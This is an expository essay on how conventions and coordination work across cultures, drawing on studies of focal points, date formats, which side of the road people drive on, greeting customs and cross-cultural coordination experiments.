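For each question, Abitbol tested whether the cultures in his sample differed in how often they chose the focal answer. He reports no significant difference at the 5% level, but his appendix lists a p-value of 0.048 for the meeting time, just under that threshold. This is weak evidence of a cultural difference, because nine independent tests would have a 37% chance of producing at least one such result even if the cultures were identical. The other eight results are also weak evidence that the cultures are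 alike. The tests appear to compare five groups, which would average about 40 members each, and a difference of ten percentage points between two groups of that size could easily be due to luck.

These tests also don't show whether an international group coordinates less well than a national one. Abitbol concludes that his data don't let him reject the hypothesis that the two kinds of group coordinate equally well, but testing it would require comparing his sample with the earlier ones. On some questions, the gap between those samples and his is too large to be luck. For the upper-left square, Schelling's 59% and Abitbol's 18% differ by more than five standard errors.

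It is hard to tell what caused the gap. Abitbol had no control group from a single country answering the same online questionnaire, so culture isn't the only thing that changed between Schelling's study and his. His players had no money at stake and nobody to explain the task to them. For the grid, they had to remember a square and mark it on the next page, which could have led to mistakes. In a slightly later experiment by Zuckerman and colleagues, however, about half of the Israeli students chose the upper-left square. The fifty years since Schelling's study therefore don't explain the low figure alone, but the online format still could.

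Carelessness alone wouldn't explain all of the results. Careless players might still agree on the two piles but do badly on the map, because dividing 100 equally takes less thought than studying a map. The answers for noon are harder to explain this way, since noon is as easy to think of as an equal split.

Other features of the study probably hid differences between cultures. The players read English and belonged to the same online community, and most had a university degree. An American and an Egyptian who both belong to this community may share more reference points than two strangers from those countries would. The English wording also put "heads" before "tails" for everybody, which could by itself have produced some of the agreement on heads.

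Abitbol also varied what players thought about their partners. One group saw an invitation, game title and questions that all referred to a partner "from another culture", and answered questions about their own background before playing. The other group read only that a computer would pair them with someone at random, and answered the background questions afterwards. The two groups' levels of agreement didn't differ significantly on any question, though the map question came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.062).

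Sontuoso and Bhatia's players knew which country their partner lived in. Players told only that their partner was from "another culture" learned that their own habits might not work, but not what would work instead. A Brazilian with a foreign partner couldn't know whether to say London, Beijing or Cairo. The group without this hint may also have expected foreign partners, since the invitation went to members of an international website. So the comparison between the two groups doesn't show that people ignore a partner's culture.

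Abitbol suggests that a universal human ability to coordinate may help produce culture, rather than culture producing coordination. His results fit this idea, but an international community that had already built a shared culture in English could also produce them. Asking the same questions in several languages, with some pairs from one country and some from two, would better distinguish these explanations.

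### What day is 03/04/2026?

Dates cause trouble more often than hypothetical meetings do. Most Americans read 03/04/2026 as March 4, a Wednesday, while most people in Britain and many other countries read it as April 3, a Friday. The writer and the reader just want to have the same day in mind, and neither cares which order they use.

Suppose the two heavy parcels carry a label that tells the loaders to move them on 03/04/2026. This time, 98% of people in population A read the month first and 98% of people in population B read the day first. (These numbers are made up too.) The loaders have to turn up on the same day:

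| Pair | Calculation | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both from A, or both from B | 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 | 0.96 |
| One from each | 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98 | 0.04 |

Within each population the custom works almost perfectly, so a mixed pair does far worse than the 0.38 they managed when reaching for the parcels. The date 13/04/2026 must mean the 13th of April, because there is no thirteenth month. But 132 dates a year have a day and a month that are both 12 or lower and differ from each other, so either reading gives a real date, and the loaders discover the mistake only when one of them turns up at the warehouse alone.

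The order of day and month is a convention, since Americans would switch if everybody else did. The first day of the week is also a convention, and it causes a similar problem. American calendars usually begin the week on Sunday and British ones on Monday. A colleague who promises on a Sunday to finish a job "later this week" has until Saturday if her week began that morning, but only until midnight if it began the previous Monday. Many people would ask which she meant, but someone who has never seen the other kind of calendar might not think to ask.

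Software has to pick one of these customs whenever it shows a date or a calendar. Many programs take them from the Common Locale Data Repository, or CLDR, a public collection of regional customs that the Unicode Consortium maintains. The same organisation maintains the standard that assigns codes to the characters of the world's scripts. A locale usually combines a language with a region, so that en-US means English as used in the United States and en-GB means English as used in Britain. The program gives CLDR's data a locale and gets back a pattern for writing dates, among many other things. For 3 April 2026, the short patterns and the first days of the week are:

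| Locale | Short date | First day of the week |
|---|---|---|
| English, United States | 4/3/26 | Sunday |
| English, Britain | 03/04/2026 | Monday |
| German, Germany | 03.04.26 | Monday |
| Japanese, Japan | 2026/04/03 | Sunday |

CLDR lists the first day of the week by territory, with Monday as the general default. The first day is Saturday for Egypt and Friday for the Maldives. Language alone isn't enough to choose a calendar, because the first day differs even between English-speaking countries such as Britain and the United States.

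Locale data works well when a program already has an exact date to display. A calendar program can store one day and show it to an American as 4/3/26 and to a Briton as 03/04/2026, so that both arrive on the same day without knowing each other's customs. When someone types a numeric date into a message, the program has to infer which order the writer meant, and the reader's locale doesn't help. The writer's locale is a better guess, but an American living in London may use either country's order. She could avoid the problem by writing the name of the month or by using the international standard ISO 8601, which puts the year first, then the month, then the day.

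If a program's locale specifies English but no region, CLDR's data supplies the American date order. A user in India or Ireland may then see the month first, although that isn't the usual order there.

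## Sides of the road and other conventions kept up by mutual expectation

Drivers who meet head-on have to agree on a side. Each driver should keep to the side she expects most others to use, even if she would prefer the other side on an empty road.

Unlike a reading habit, keeping to one side of the road lasts mainly because other people do it, and either side is stable once most drivers use it. *Spontaneous order*, a blog post on the origin of conventions, points out that we therefore can't explain a country's choice by comparing a world where everyone drives on the left with one where everyone drives on the right. We have to look at how the country came to drive on its side.

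Today 165 countries and territories drive on the right and 75 on the left. The left-hand group has about a third of the world's population and a quarter of its roads. In 1919 each group had 104 territories, but 34 of those on the left had switched to the right by 1986.

A convention about which side to drive on can hold without a law. In *Social Norms*, the economist Peyton Young (2007) uses driving as an example of a norm that needs no social enforcement, because anyone who ignores it risks an accident. In Japan, people kept left for centuries before the law required it in 1924. Some places long had no rule at all. A visitor to Paris in 1827 wrote that coachmen drove on either side and jostled each other. In *The Economics of Convention*, Young (1996) imagines drivers getting out to negotiate who goes where every time they meet. Coachmen could do something like this by eye at low speed,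 but cars move too fast for it.

Habit still plays a part, since drivers don't work out which side to use each time they drive. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Complex Evolution of a Simple Traffic Convention*, simulated drivers choosing sides and found that habit often helped them converge on one side and stay there. Habit can also be dangerous. A British driver in France knows that everyone keeps right, but may still drift to the left when she pulls out of an empty car park.

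### How a convention forms without a plan

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed how people could settle on one option even if they know little about each other and don't reason very far. In his model, pairs of players meet again and again, and each player does the following:

1. She looks at a sample of recent choices by other people.
2. She usually picks the best response to that sample, which in a pure coordination game is the option most of them chose.
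3. With a small probability, she picks at random instead, because she is distracted or wants to experiment.

To see what this does, suppose the workers from the parcels example share one large warehouse, with 70% from population A and 30% from population B. At first they all follow the defaults they brought with them, so 65% of them reach left. Then they start to watch each other. Each worker remembers five recent reaches and goes with the majority, except that one time in ten she chooses at random. If a share p of recent reaches went left, the next share is

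0.9 × [p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²] + 0.05

The bracket is the probability that at least three of the five remembered reaches went left, and the 0.05 comes from random choices that happen to go left. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Round | Share reaching left | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 65% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 74% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 85% | 0.74 |
| 3 | 92% | 0.86 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.90 |

The share levels off near 95% because 5% of reaches still go to the right through random choice. Nobody planned the convention, and the workers from B have given up the default they arrived with.

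Once the convention exists, it is hard to change. With 95% reaching left, a worker will remember a majority of rightward reaches less than once in 800 times. To reverse the convention, many workers would have to make the same mistake at about the same time. If enough of them did, the process in the table would run just as quickly in the other direction. In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, Young (2015) describes long stability followed by sudden change as typical of norms.

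He also gives a version of the model in which people make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. With two options, the probability of choosing left is

P(left) = e^(βU(left)) / (e^(βU(left)) + e^(βU(right)))

where U is the payoff a player expects from each option, given what others are doing, and β measures how strongly payoffs affect her choice. If β is zero, she tosses a coin, and if it is very large, she almost always makes the better choice. This version suits driving better, because a driver has far more reason to avoid the wrong side than a loader has to avoid the wrong parcel.

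The model predicts that a population will agree on a convention, but when all matches are worth the same, it can't predict which one, because that depends on early choices and mistakes. Two populations that rarely meet may therefore end up with different conventions even if they are otherwise alike, which Young calls "local conformity/global diversity".

An experiment by Centola and Baronchelli, which Young reviews, shows conventions forming. They showed pairs of people a picture of a face and rewarded them if they independently gave it the same name. Each trial had between 24 and 96 people and lasted 25 rounds. The players learned only what their own partners had said. When any two players could be paired, one name was dominant by round 10 and had displaced all the others by round 24. When players were arranged in a ring and paired only with their four nearest neighbors, a typical trial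 had five local names by round 10, with contested borders between them.

Italy's roads once looked rather like that ring. In 1901 the government let each province set its own traffic rules. Milan and Turin drove on the left, while the provinces of Brescia and Como, near Milan, drove on the right. Young's 1996 article uses the history of driving in Europe to illustrate his theory. The history fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because wars and governments caused many of the changes that happen by chance in the model.

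### Sweden and Samoa change sides

In Young's model, if one convention is better for everybody than another, a population will probably be using the better one in the long run, but getting there can take a very long time. Swedes had driven on the left since about 1734. By the 1960s, about 90% of their cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right because the driver sits near the middle of the road and can see past the vehicle in front. Neighbouring Norway and Finland also drove on the right. But no driver could benefit from switching alone, and in a 1955 referendum, 83% voted to stay on the left.

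Parliament approved the change anyway in 1963 and set it for 5:00 in the morning on Sunday, 3 September 1967. Workers had to move road signs, repaint markings and rebuild junctions. Bus companies needed vehicles with doors on the other side, so that passengers wouldn't step out into traffic. The government ran a long publicity campaign and put the campaign's logo, a large H for *höger* (right), on everyday items such as milk cartons. In the early hours of the changeover day, most private traffic had to stay off the roads. Any vehicles still out had to stop at 4:50, move across to the right, and wait until 5:00.

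Samoa switched from driving on the right to driving on the left in 2009, mainly so that people could buy cheaper used cars from Australia, New Zealand and Japan. Of its 18,000 vehicles, 14,000 were designed for driving on the right, and the government refused to pay to convert them. Opponents founded a political party and challenged the change in court, and about 18,000 people demonstrated against it, in a country of fewer than 200,000. At 5:50 on the morning of Monday, 7 September, a radio announcement told drivers to stop, and at 6:00 another told them to move to the left.

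When everyone hears the same broadcast about switching sides of the road, and knows that everyone else is listening, each driver can expect the others to switch. Philosophers and economists call this common knowledge. Private letters could not create it, because a driver who gets one can't be sure that the others have read theirs. If she doubts it, keeping to the old side may be safer.

Nearly all drivers also have to switch at the same time. If 1% forgot, someone who met 100 cars would have a 63% chance of meeting at least one on the wrong side. Austria changed region by region between 1921 and 1938, but drivers within each region still had to switch together.

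In Sweden the accident rate fell sharply after the change but soon rose to near its old level. People probably drove carefully while the new side felt strange, then relaxed when they got used to it. Temporary speed limits probably helped as well. If the right had been the safer side, the improvement should have lasted. Samoa reported no incidents during its changeover, but it had declared two days of public holiday, banned alcohol sales for three days and set up dozens of police checkpoints. Stricter enforcement of speed limits and seat belt use began at the same time, so we can't tell how well drivers would have coped without these measures.

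### Where the two systems meet

People drive on the left in Thailand and on the right in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. At most of Thailand's crossings with these neighbours, traffic lights stop one stream of traffic while the other changes sides. Other crossings use interchanges, so nobody has to stop. On the road between Guyana, where people drive on the left, and Brazil, where they drive on the right, one lane passes under the other near the bridge to swap the two streams.

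None of these arrangements requires a driver to know where the oncoming driver is from. A Thai driver, who keeps left at home, keeps right in Laos whether she meets Laotians or other Thais, and expects them all to do the same, because the convention depends on the road rather than on a driver's nationality or car.

The boundaries between conventions don't always match national borders either. Hong Kong drives on the left and mainland China on the right, and in 2006 vehicles made about 31,100 trips a day through the busiest crossing between them. Okinawa returned to Japanese control in 1972 but kept driving on the right until 1978, when it switched to the left like the rest of Japan. For those six years, a driver's Japanese nationality wasn't enough to predict which side she drove on. The side can even depend on the kind of traffic within one city, as in Madrid, where cars keep right but metro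 trains run on the left.

### Pedestrians and escalators

Pedestrians, like drivers, need to pass each other without colliding, but they seldom have a law that sets which side to use. *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (2009) treats a head-on meeting between two walkers as a choice between left and right, and suggests that people favour one side because passing is easier when both choose the same one. On this view, the preference is a convention and could differ between cultures. The paper proposes looking for a side preference in crowded places without cars, to test whether walkers can develop one on their own or just copy the traffic.

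Pedestrians' measured preferences for one side are much weaker than drivers'. In Japan, *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (2019) had 32 people walk down a symmetric corridor with a box in the way. In four versions with different boxes, 17 to 20 of them (53% to 63%) turned left. The paper suggests a link with Japan's left-hand traffic and with the rule of passing on the left in its subway stations. But if each walker had tossed a coin, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would occur about one time in five. The walkers also had nobody to coordinate with, since they were avoiding a box.

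*Go left or right?* (2019) studied people who did have others to avoid. In circle antipode experiments, participants stand around a circle and all walk to the opposite point, so they meet near the middle. In 68.75% of cases the walker went round on the right. One participant went left in every experiment he joined, but the overall split didn't come from a mixture of people who always went right and people who always went left, and most participants seem to have favoured one side without always choosing it.

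If two of these walkers met and chose independently, they would match only about 57% of the time. Real pedestrians do better because they can slow down, watch each other and correct a wrong guess, although sometimes both still step the same way twice. A weak preference can also grow in a crowd. The model in the 2009 paper reproduced the side preference seen in real crowds only if it combined a bias in individual walkers with frequent encounters. The paper also mentions that planners of walkways and escape routes should consider crowds from several countries with different side preferences.

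On escalators in Tokyo, people usually stand on the left and leave the right for people walking. In Osaka they stand on the right. People in both cities drive on the left and read the same script, so neither traffic nor reading direction can explain the difference. A common explanation is that Osaka's custom began with announcements in a railway station in the late 1960s, before the 1970 World Expo. Whether or not that is true, both sides work equally well, so a small early influence could have been enough to establish the custom.

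Visitors to Osaka can adapt easily, even if they don't know there is a custom, because they see the line of people before they step on the escalator. For years, railway companies in Japan have asked passengers to stand still on both sides, but the first person to stand on the walking side blocks everyone who wants to walk. As with the Swedish drivers, people may be slow to change even if they wouldn't mind the new arrangement, because nobody wants to go first.

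### The first cheek in France

Two people who greet each other with kisses on the cheek have less time to adjust. If they start on different cheeks, they may bump noses or kiss on the lips. For *Can Population-Level Laterality Stem from Social Pressures?* (2015), Chapelain, Pimbert and colleagues spent two weeks in each of ten French cities, watching people greet each other outside schools, university restaurants and cinemas. They recorded 10,691 greetings and kept 5,472 for their main analysis after removing repeat appearances by the same person.

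| City | Greetings | Usual first cheek | Share starting there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lille | 221 | Right | 100% |
| Rennes | 443 | Right | 99% |
| Bordeaux | 605 | Right | 98% |
| Aix-en-Provence | 640 | Left | 96% |
| Rouen | 557 | Left | 90% |
| Montpellier | 622 | Left | 83% |
| Strasbourg | 425 | Left | 78% |
| Toulouse | 739 | Left | 76% |
| Lyon | 598 | Left | 73% |
| Besançon | 622 | Left | 61% |

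(The article gives 75% for Lyon, but its own count of 438 out of 598 comes to 73%.)

On average, about 85% of a city's greetings began on the same cheek. Cities differed in which cheek came first, even though all these people share a nationality and nearly all will have learned to read from left to right. Handedness doesn't seem to matter either. In an online questionnaire, 36% of 1,846 right-handers and 39% of 278 left-handers said they started on the left cheek. Chapelain and colleagues conclude that people adjust to those around them. They add that some of the people they watched, such as students, must have moved from cities with the opposite custom, and that the shares could be so high only if these people had changed sides.

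The shares in the table describe what pairs did, which may differ from what each person would have done by default. In a written survey of 69 people in Rennes, 87% said they would start on the right cheek, while 99% of the greetings observed there did. If 87% of people do default to the right, and a pair starts on the left only when both people default to the left, then 98% of greetings would start on the right, close to the observed 99%. People from Rennes may therefore differ more than their greetings suggest, with the minority giving way when they meet someone from the majority.

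A larger online survey, with 43,200 replies from France's 96 *départements* (administrative districts), shows how the custom varies across the country. A significant majority favoured the right cheek in 52 districts and the left in 14. Districts less than about 300 kilometres apart tended to resemble each other, while those more than 500 kilometres apart tended to differ. Young's model predicts this pattern if people mostly greet those who live nearby. The majorities were smaller than those observed on the street, perhaps because a district can contain towns with different customs.

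Age can matter as well as place. In nine of the cities, almost everybody gave two kisses. In Montpellier, 87% of adults gave three, but 61% of those aged 11 to 18 gave one. A newcomer to Montpellier would need to know the local custom to choose which cheek to start with, and would have to judge the other person's age to guess the number of kisses.

### Which population counts

Someone's upbringing is a reasonable first guide to habits such as the direction in which she scans a row, but for a convention, where she is now and whom she is dealing with matter more. The relevant population might be everyone on a road, in a city or in one age group, and the same person can belong to several such groups in a day.

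The workers in the parcels example could also settle on different conventions in different warehouses. Suppose a second warehouse has the proportions reversed, with 30% of its workers from population A and 70% from population B. At the start, 55% of reaches go right. If workers again watched five reaches and followed the majority, that share would climb to about 95%. But the initial lead is small, so a few chance reaches to the left early on could make a small crew settle on the left instead.

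If the convention settles on the right, a worker from A who joins the second warehouse will soon reach right nearly all the time. If the robot there used only the fact that she came from A, where 80% of people reach left, it would reach left to match her and pick the same parcel as her about one time in twenty.

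## When people from different populations play together

Most of the evidence comes from populations that researchers tested separately, as Mizrahi and colleagues did with their Chinese and Israeli students. The match rate of 0.38 for a mixed pair reaching for the parcels depends on people choosing as they would at home. They may choose differently if they know their partner comes from somewhere else, although Abitbol's players showed no significant response to a hint that their partner came from another culture.

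Other researchers have paired people from different populations in games where the players usually care which match they get. The results therefore apply less directly to the parcels, but they show whether people foresee what a foreign partner will do.

### Equal shares or a larger total

Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, studied more than 1,000 people online, most of them in India or the United States. Two players each chose one of three outcomes, and they earned money only if they chose the same one. The payoffs in cents, with player X's first, were:

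| | Y chooses equal shares | Y chooses "X gets more" | Y chooses "Y gets more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X chooses equal shares** | 30, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **X chooses "X gets more"** | 0, 0 | 50, 20 | 0, 0 |
| **X chooses "Y gets more"** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 20, 50 |

All three matches are Nash equilibria. The equal one pays each player 30 cents. The unequal ones pay 70 cents in total, so a pair that took turns getting the 50 would average 35 cents each. But in a single choice, the players have to agree on who gets the 50. If both want an unequal outcome and each picks one of the two at random, they match half the time and average 17.5 cents each. Equal shares avoid this problem because there is only one equal outcome.

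A player's best choice depends on what she expects of her partner. If she thinks there is more than a 62.5% chance that her partner will choose equal shares, she should choose them too. Equal shares would then bring her more than 0.625 × 30 = 18.75 cents on average, while trying for 50 cents would bring her less than 0.375 × 50 = 18.75 cents, even if every partner who didn't choose equal shares let her have the 50. If she thinks the chance is lower, an unequal outcome may be better for her, sometimes even the one that pays her less. In *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014), a press release from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Jackson explains that a player who expects her partner to insist on an unequal split may settle for 20 cents, because otherwise she gets nothing.

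Most players chose equal shares, but Jackson and Xing found that people in India chose the unequal outcomes significantly more often than people in the United States and responded more strongly to a prompt to play unequally. Players predicted the choices of people from their own population more accurately than those of foreigners. They also matched significantly more often and earned significantly more when their partner came from their own population.

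According to *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game*, the Indian players could usually tell when other Indians would go for an unequal split, but they wrongly expected the same of Americans. The Americans also wrongly expected the Indians to play like Americans. Jackson's explanation is that people weren't necessarily aware of the differences and projected their own culture onto the other.

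If people expect foreigners to behave like people at home, they have no reason to change their own choices, and the simple formula for mixed pairs should work fairly well. Sontuoso and Bhatia's players adjusted their choices when their partner was foreign, perhaps because Americans and Britons know that they use different words for some things. But an American may not know that Indians divide money differently in a game she has never seen.

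### Different habits and wrong predictions

The parcels example suggests that we can't divide the loss in mixed pairs into a part that comes from different choices and a part that comes from wrong predictions. Suppose a worker from A, where 80% of people reach left, is paired with a worker from B, where 30% do. A worker who adapts knows the other population's default and reaches for the side it favours, while one who doesn't adapt chooses as she would at home.

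| Who adapts | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.38 |
| Only the worker from A | 0.70 |
| Only the worker from B | 0.80 |
| Both | 0 |

When exactly one member of a mixed pair adapts to the other's habits, the pair does better than two workers from the same population, who match with probability 0.68 in A and 0.58 in B. The difference in habits is then harmless, and projecting one's own habits onto a foreigner would also be harmless if the two populations had the same habits. The loss arises only when people have different habits and also fail to allow for the difference, so it can't be divided into separate amounts for each cause.

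The bottom row shows that knowing about the other population isn't enough either. The worker from A reaches right because people from B usually do, and the worker from B reaches left because people from A usually do, so they miss each other every time. They also need to know which of them will adapt. Jackson and Xing's mixed pairs could therefore have done worse if both players had better predicted the other population's usual choice, unless they had also predicted each other's adjustments.

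We can't tell from the experiment why the two populations chose differently. The participants in India and the United States differed in income as well as culture, and 20 cents buys more in India. Someone who needs the money more may be quicker to accept the smaller share rather than risk getting nothing. With over a thousand participants, even a fairly small difference can also be statistically significant. The finding that people did better with partners from their own country is more useful here than any account of Indian or American culture, because mixed pairs do worse whatever causes the difference.

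### A partner's gender as a tie-break

Two players who would both accept an unequal outcome still need a way to determine who gets more. They could use a visible difference between them, such as age, rank or gender, but only if both draw the same conclusion from it.

Adriani, Pompeo and Sonderegger (2021), in *Gender Effects in the Battle of the Sexes*, found that people in India and Norway responded to a partner's gender in opposite ways. In India, players were more "hawkish" when facing a woman, which roughly means they were readier to go for the outcome that favoured them and leave the other person to give way. This effect occurred only among less educated participants, and mainly among the women. In Norway, highly educated men were more hawkish when facing another man, and no other group showed an effect.

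These results are more complicated than a rule such as "the man gets more". If the Indian women press harder against other women, two of them are more likely to clash. Two highly educated Norwegian men are more likely to clash for the same reason. The habits would help most when a man and a woman play together, if one holds back and the other doesn't.

Suppose one of these Indian women played Jackson and Xing's game with one of these Norwegian men. She holds back because he is a man, and he holds back because she is a woman. If each chose the outcome that gives the other 50 cents, both would get nothing. The real participants might not behave this way in a different game, but the example shows how two people can fail to coordinate when both use the same visible fact to break a tie but each defers to the other.

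Adriani and colleagues suggest that how much players dislike inequality depends on the other person's gender, and that culture and gender norms influence this. If so, gender affects how much people care about each outcome as well as what they expect. Producing matches isn't enough to make this kind of tie-break acceptable. If everyone agreed that men get the 50, mixed couples would coordinate perfectly, but the women would always get the 20.

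### The stag hunt

In another kind of coordination problem, everybody agrees which match is best, but trying for it is risky. The standard example is the stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can catch a hare alone, but a hare is a much smaller meal, and if one hunter chases one, the stag escapes.

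Brooks, Hoff and Pandey (2018), in *Cultural impediments to learning to cooperate*, used a version with two players in rural India. Each player got six tokens per round, worth a rupee each, and contributed either six or two of them. The experimenters described the choice in these neutral terms, but contributing six corresponds to hunting the stag and contributing two to hunting a hare. The table gives the gains and losses in rupees, with the player's first and his partner's second:

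| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player hunts stag** | 4, 4 | −3, 1 |
| **Player hunts hare** | 1, −3 | 1, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt the stag, and also for both to hunt hares. Suppose a player thinks his partner will hunt the stag with probability p. If he hunts the stag too, he gains an average of 4p − 3(1 − p), or 7p − 3. If he hunts hares, he always gains 1. He should hunt the stag only if p is above 4/7, or about 57%.

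A player who feels less sure about foreigners than about people from home might fall below this threshold with a foreign partner. *Ambiguity when playing coordination games across cultures* describes a test of this idea with British and East Asian students at the University of Exeter. The researchers expected players to choose more safely with a partner from a different culture, because they would be less sure what to expect. But they found no significant difference among the East Asian students.

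Students at the same university have a lot in common, so a later experiment, reported in 2024, used one university in China and one in the United States. Participants played a stag hunt online. Those at the US university chose the risky but more efficient option more often with partners at the Chinese university than with partners at their own. The effect was strongest among women. Men at the Chinese university took the risk less often with American partners than with partners at their own university.

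So people do treat foreign partners differently, but not always more cautiously. One explanation is that the American students expected Chinese students to be more cooperative than their own classmates, while the Chinese men expected less cooperation from Americans. A difference in expectations changes someone's choice only if it crosses the threshold, and it can make them either more or less cautious. With the payoffs above, someone who thinks classmates have a 55% chance of hunting the stag and foreigners a 60% chance should hunt a hare with classmates and a stag with foreigners.

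These changes in behaviour can also work against each other. An American who becomes more trusting because her partner is Chinese may lose out if he becomes less trusting because she is American. The researchers nevertheless concluded that playing across cultures can sometimes make outcomes more efficient. This is consistent with Jackson and Xing's findings, because their players disagreed about which outcome to aim for. In a stag hunt, players already know which outcome their partner would like best, so a favourable stereotype about foreigners can be enough to help.

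People from the same village can also treat each other as members of different groups. Chakravarty, Fonseca and colleagues (2015), in *Religious fragmentation, social identity and cooperation*, had 516 Hindu and Muslim villagers in India play the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. In religiously mixed villages, people cooperated more with members of their own religion than with those of the other, though the difference was smaller in the stag hunt.

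This suggests that the villagers' problem was partly a lack of goodwill rather than uncertainty. A selfish player will cooperate in the stag hunt if she is confident enough that her partner will, but in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma she has no reason to cooperate, however confident she is. If the villagers had merely found people of the other religion harder to predict, we would expect a larger difference in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma.

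### How pairs respond to a failed match

Brooks and colleagues wanted to compare groups who were more alike than people in different countries. In each of ten villages in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, they recruited men from high castes and men from low castes formerly treated as untouchable. The two groups speak the same language and live in separate hamlets of the same villages, and their levels of education and wealth now overlap. Brookings' *Learning to cooperate and a culture of honor* reports 122 participants.

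Each man played five rounds with an anonymous partner of his own caste status and five with one of the other status, in random order. He knew only that his partner was a high-caste or low-caste man from his village. Plastic tokens in a box recorded what both players had done in each round.

In the first round, 68% of low-caste men and 53% of high-caste men hunted the stag, which puts the two groups on opposite sides of the 57% threshold. If the men behaved the same way with everyone, hunting the stag would bring an average gain of 1.76 rupees with a low-caste partner and 0.71 rupees with a high-caste partner. A hare brings 1 rupee, so a man who knew these figures would hunt the stag with a low-caste partner but not with a high-caste one.

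The larger difference emerged after the first round. The share of low-caste pairs in which both men hunted the stag rose from 27% in the first round to 67% in the fifth, and it stayed between 67% and 80% in the next five rounds, when the men had new partners. Among high-caste pairs and mixed pairs, the share showed no significant trend. American university students in earlier experiments had behaved much like the low-caste pairs. The percentages for the low-caste pairs match 4, 10 and 12 pairs out of 15, so the groups seem to have been small.

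The castes differed most after a round in which one man hunted the stag and the other didn't, so that the man who had tried to cooperate lost three rupees. Marginal Revolution's *Is it harder for high-caste men to coordinate?* (2014) quotes an earlier version of the paper, in which high-caste men were 29 percentage points less likely than low-caste men to keep trying to cooperate after this loss.

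To see how much this could matter, suppose the man who hunted the hare has a 50% chance of switching to the stag in the next round. Suppose also that the man who lost money tries again 80% of the time in one group and 51% of the time in the other. (Only the gap of 29 points comes from the experiment.)

| Outcome of the next round | Loser tries again 80% of the time | Loser tries again 51% of the time |
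|---|---|---|
| Both hunt the stag | 40% | 25.5% |
| Both hunt hares | 10% | 24.5% |
| Another failed match | 50% | 50% |

In the first group, a failed match is four times as likely to lead to cooperation as to mutual hare hunting, while in the second the two outcomes are about equally likely. A failed match is followed by another just as often in both groups, but in the second group this is more often because the partner decided to cooperate just as the first man gave up.

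Brooks and colleagues think many high-caste men took the loss as an insult and retaliated. In a separate survey in 22 hamlets, they asked men how they would respond in imaginary situations in which someone harmed them. When it was unclear why the person had done it, a much larger share of high-caste men said they would retaliate outside the law. Many low-caste men said they would respond without aggression or do nothing.

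The researchers also tested other explanations. The gap between the castes was larger among men who lived in mud huts, whereas it should have been smaller among the poor if only richer men could afford to retaliate. High-caste pairs showed slightly more trust than other pairs in a separate investment game. On a psychological test, the castes did not differ significantly in how far men believed they could influence events.

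This is decent evidence against the alternatives, but it doesn't prove that retaliation was the cause, as Brooks and colleagues acknowledge. A man who switches to hares after a loss may want to punish his partner, or he may have concluded that his partner won't cooperate. A version of the game in which players could punish a partner without also protecting themselves would help distinguish these explanations.

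The mixed pairs didn't improve over time, even though one man in each pair came from a group whose members quickly learned to cooperate with each other. It takes two people to hunt a stag, so if either man gives up after a loss, the other can't restore cooperation alone. There is also a history of discrimination between castes, so we shouldn't expect every combination of a patient and an impatient population to do as badly.

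Reaching for different parcels should cause less resentment, because both workers lose the same amount and neither gains by letting the other down. Still, someone who thinks left is the obvious choice may suspect that a partner who reaches right is careless or uncooperative, especially if it happens several times.

### When uncertainty helps

In *A Theory of Strategic Uncertainty and Cultural Diversity*, Kets and Sandroni (2020) try to explain why mixing populations sometimes hurts coordination and sometimes helps. In their theory, culture affects only which option first comes to mind, and therefore how much people can learn about others by examining their own reactions. It doesn't affect what people want or earn.

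A player in their model reasons as follows:

1. She has an impulse to choose one of the options. Others can't see it, and it doesn't affect her payoff.
2. She realises that other people have impulses too. Her own is evidence about theirs, and it is better evidence about people from her own group. She works out the best response to people who follow their impulses.
3. She realises that others have reasoned in the same way, and works out the best response to that. She continues until nobody wants to change.

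Kets and Sandroni call the result an introspective equilibrium. The first step is what Mehta and colleagues call primary salience. The second is close to secondary salience, except that the player has no statistics about her population and uses herself as a sample of one.

Suppose there are two options and two cultures, and in each culture one option is more prominent. Nobody knows which, and each option is equally likely to be the prominent one. Everyone has a 90% chance of feeling an impulse towards the option that is prominent in their own culture. Two people from the same culture then share an impulse with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. If the prominent option in one culture is independent of the prominent option in the other, two people from different cultures share an impulse with probability 0.5. In a population divided equally between the cultures, the average for randomly matched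 pairs is 0.66.

If both kinds of match pay 5 and a failed match pays nothing, people should follow their impulse, because they expect most others to share it. Suppose instead that a match on the first option pays 7 and a match on the second pays 3. The first option is then better for anyone who expects more than 30% of others to choose it, since 0.3 × 7 equals 0.7 × 3. In a population with one culture, people drawn to the second option expect only 18% of others to be drawn to the first, so they stay with the second. In the mixed population, they expect 34% to be drawn to the first, so they all switch to it.

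| | One culture | Two cultures, half each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two people share an impulse | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Average payoff if both matches pay 5 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Average payoff if one match pays 7 and the other 3 | 4.1 | 7 |

When the matches are equally good, the mixed population does worse because its members are less sure what others will do. When one match is clearly better, the same uncertainty makes them rely on the payoffs. People who share a culture can keep choosing the worse option because each correctly expects the others to choose it. Kets and Sandroni suggest that this is why companies with a strong culture may fail to adopt better ways of working.

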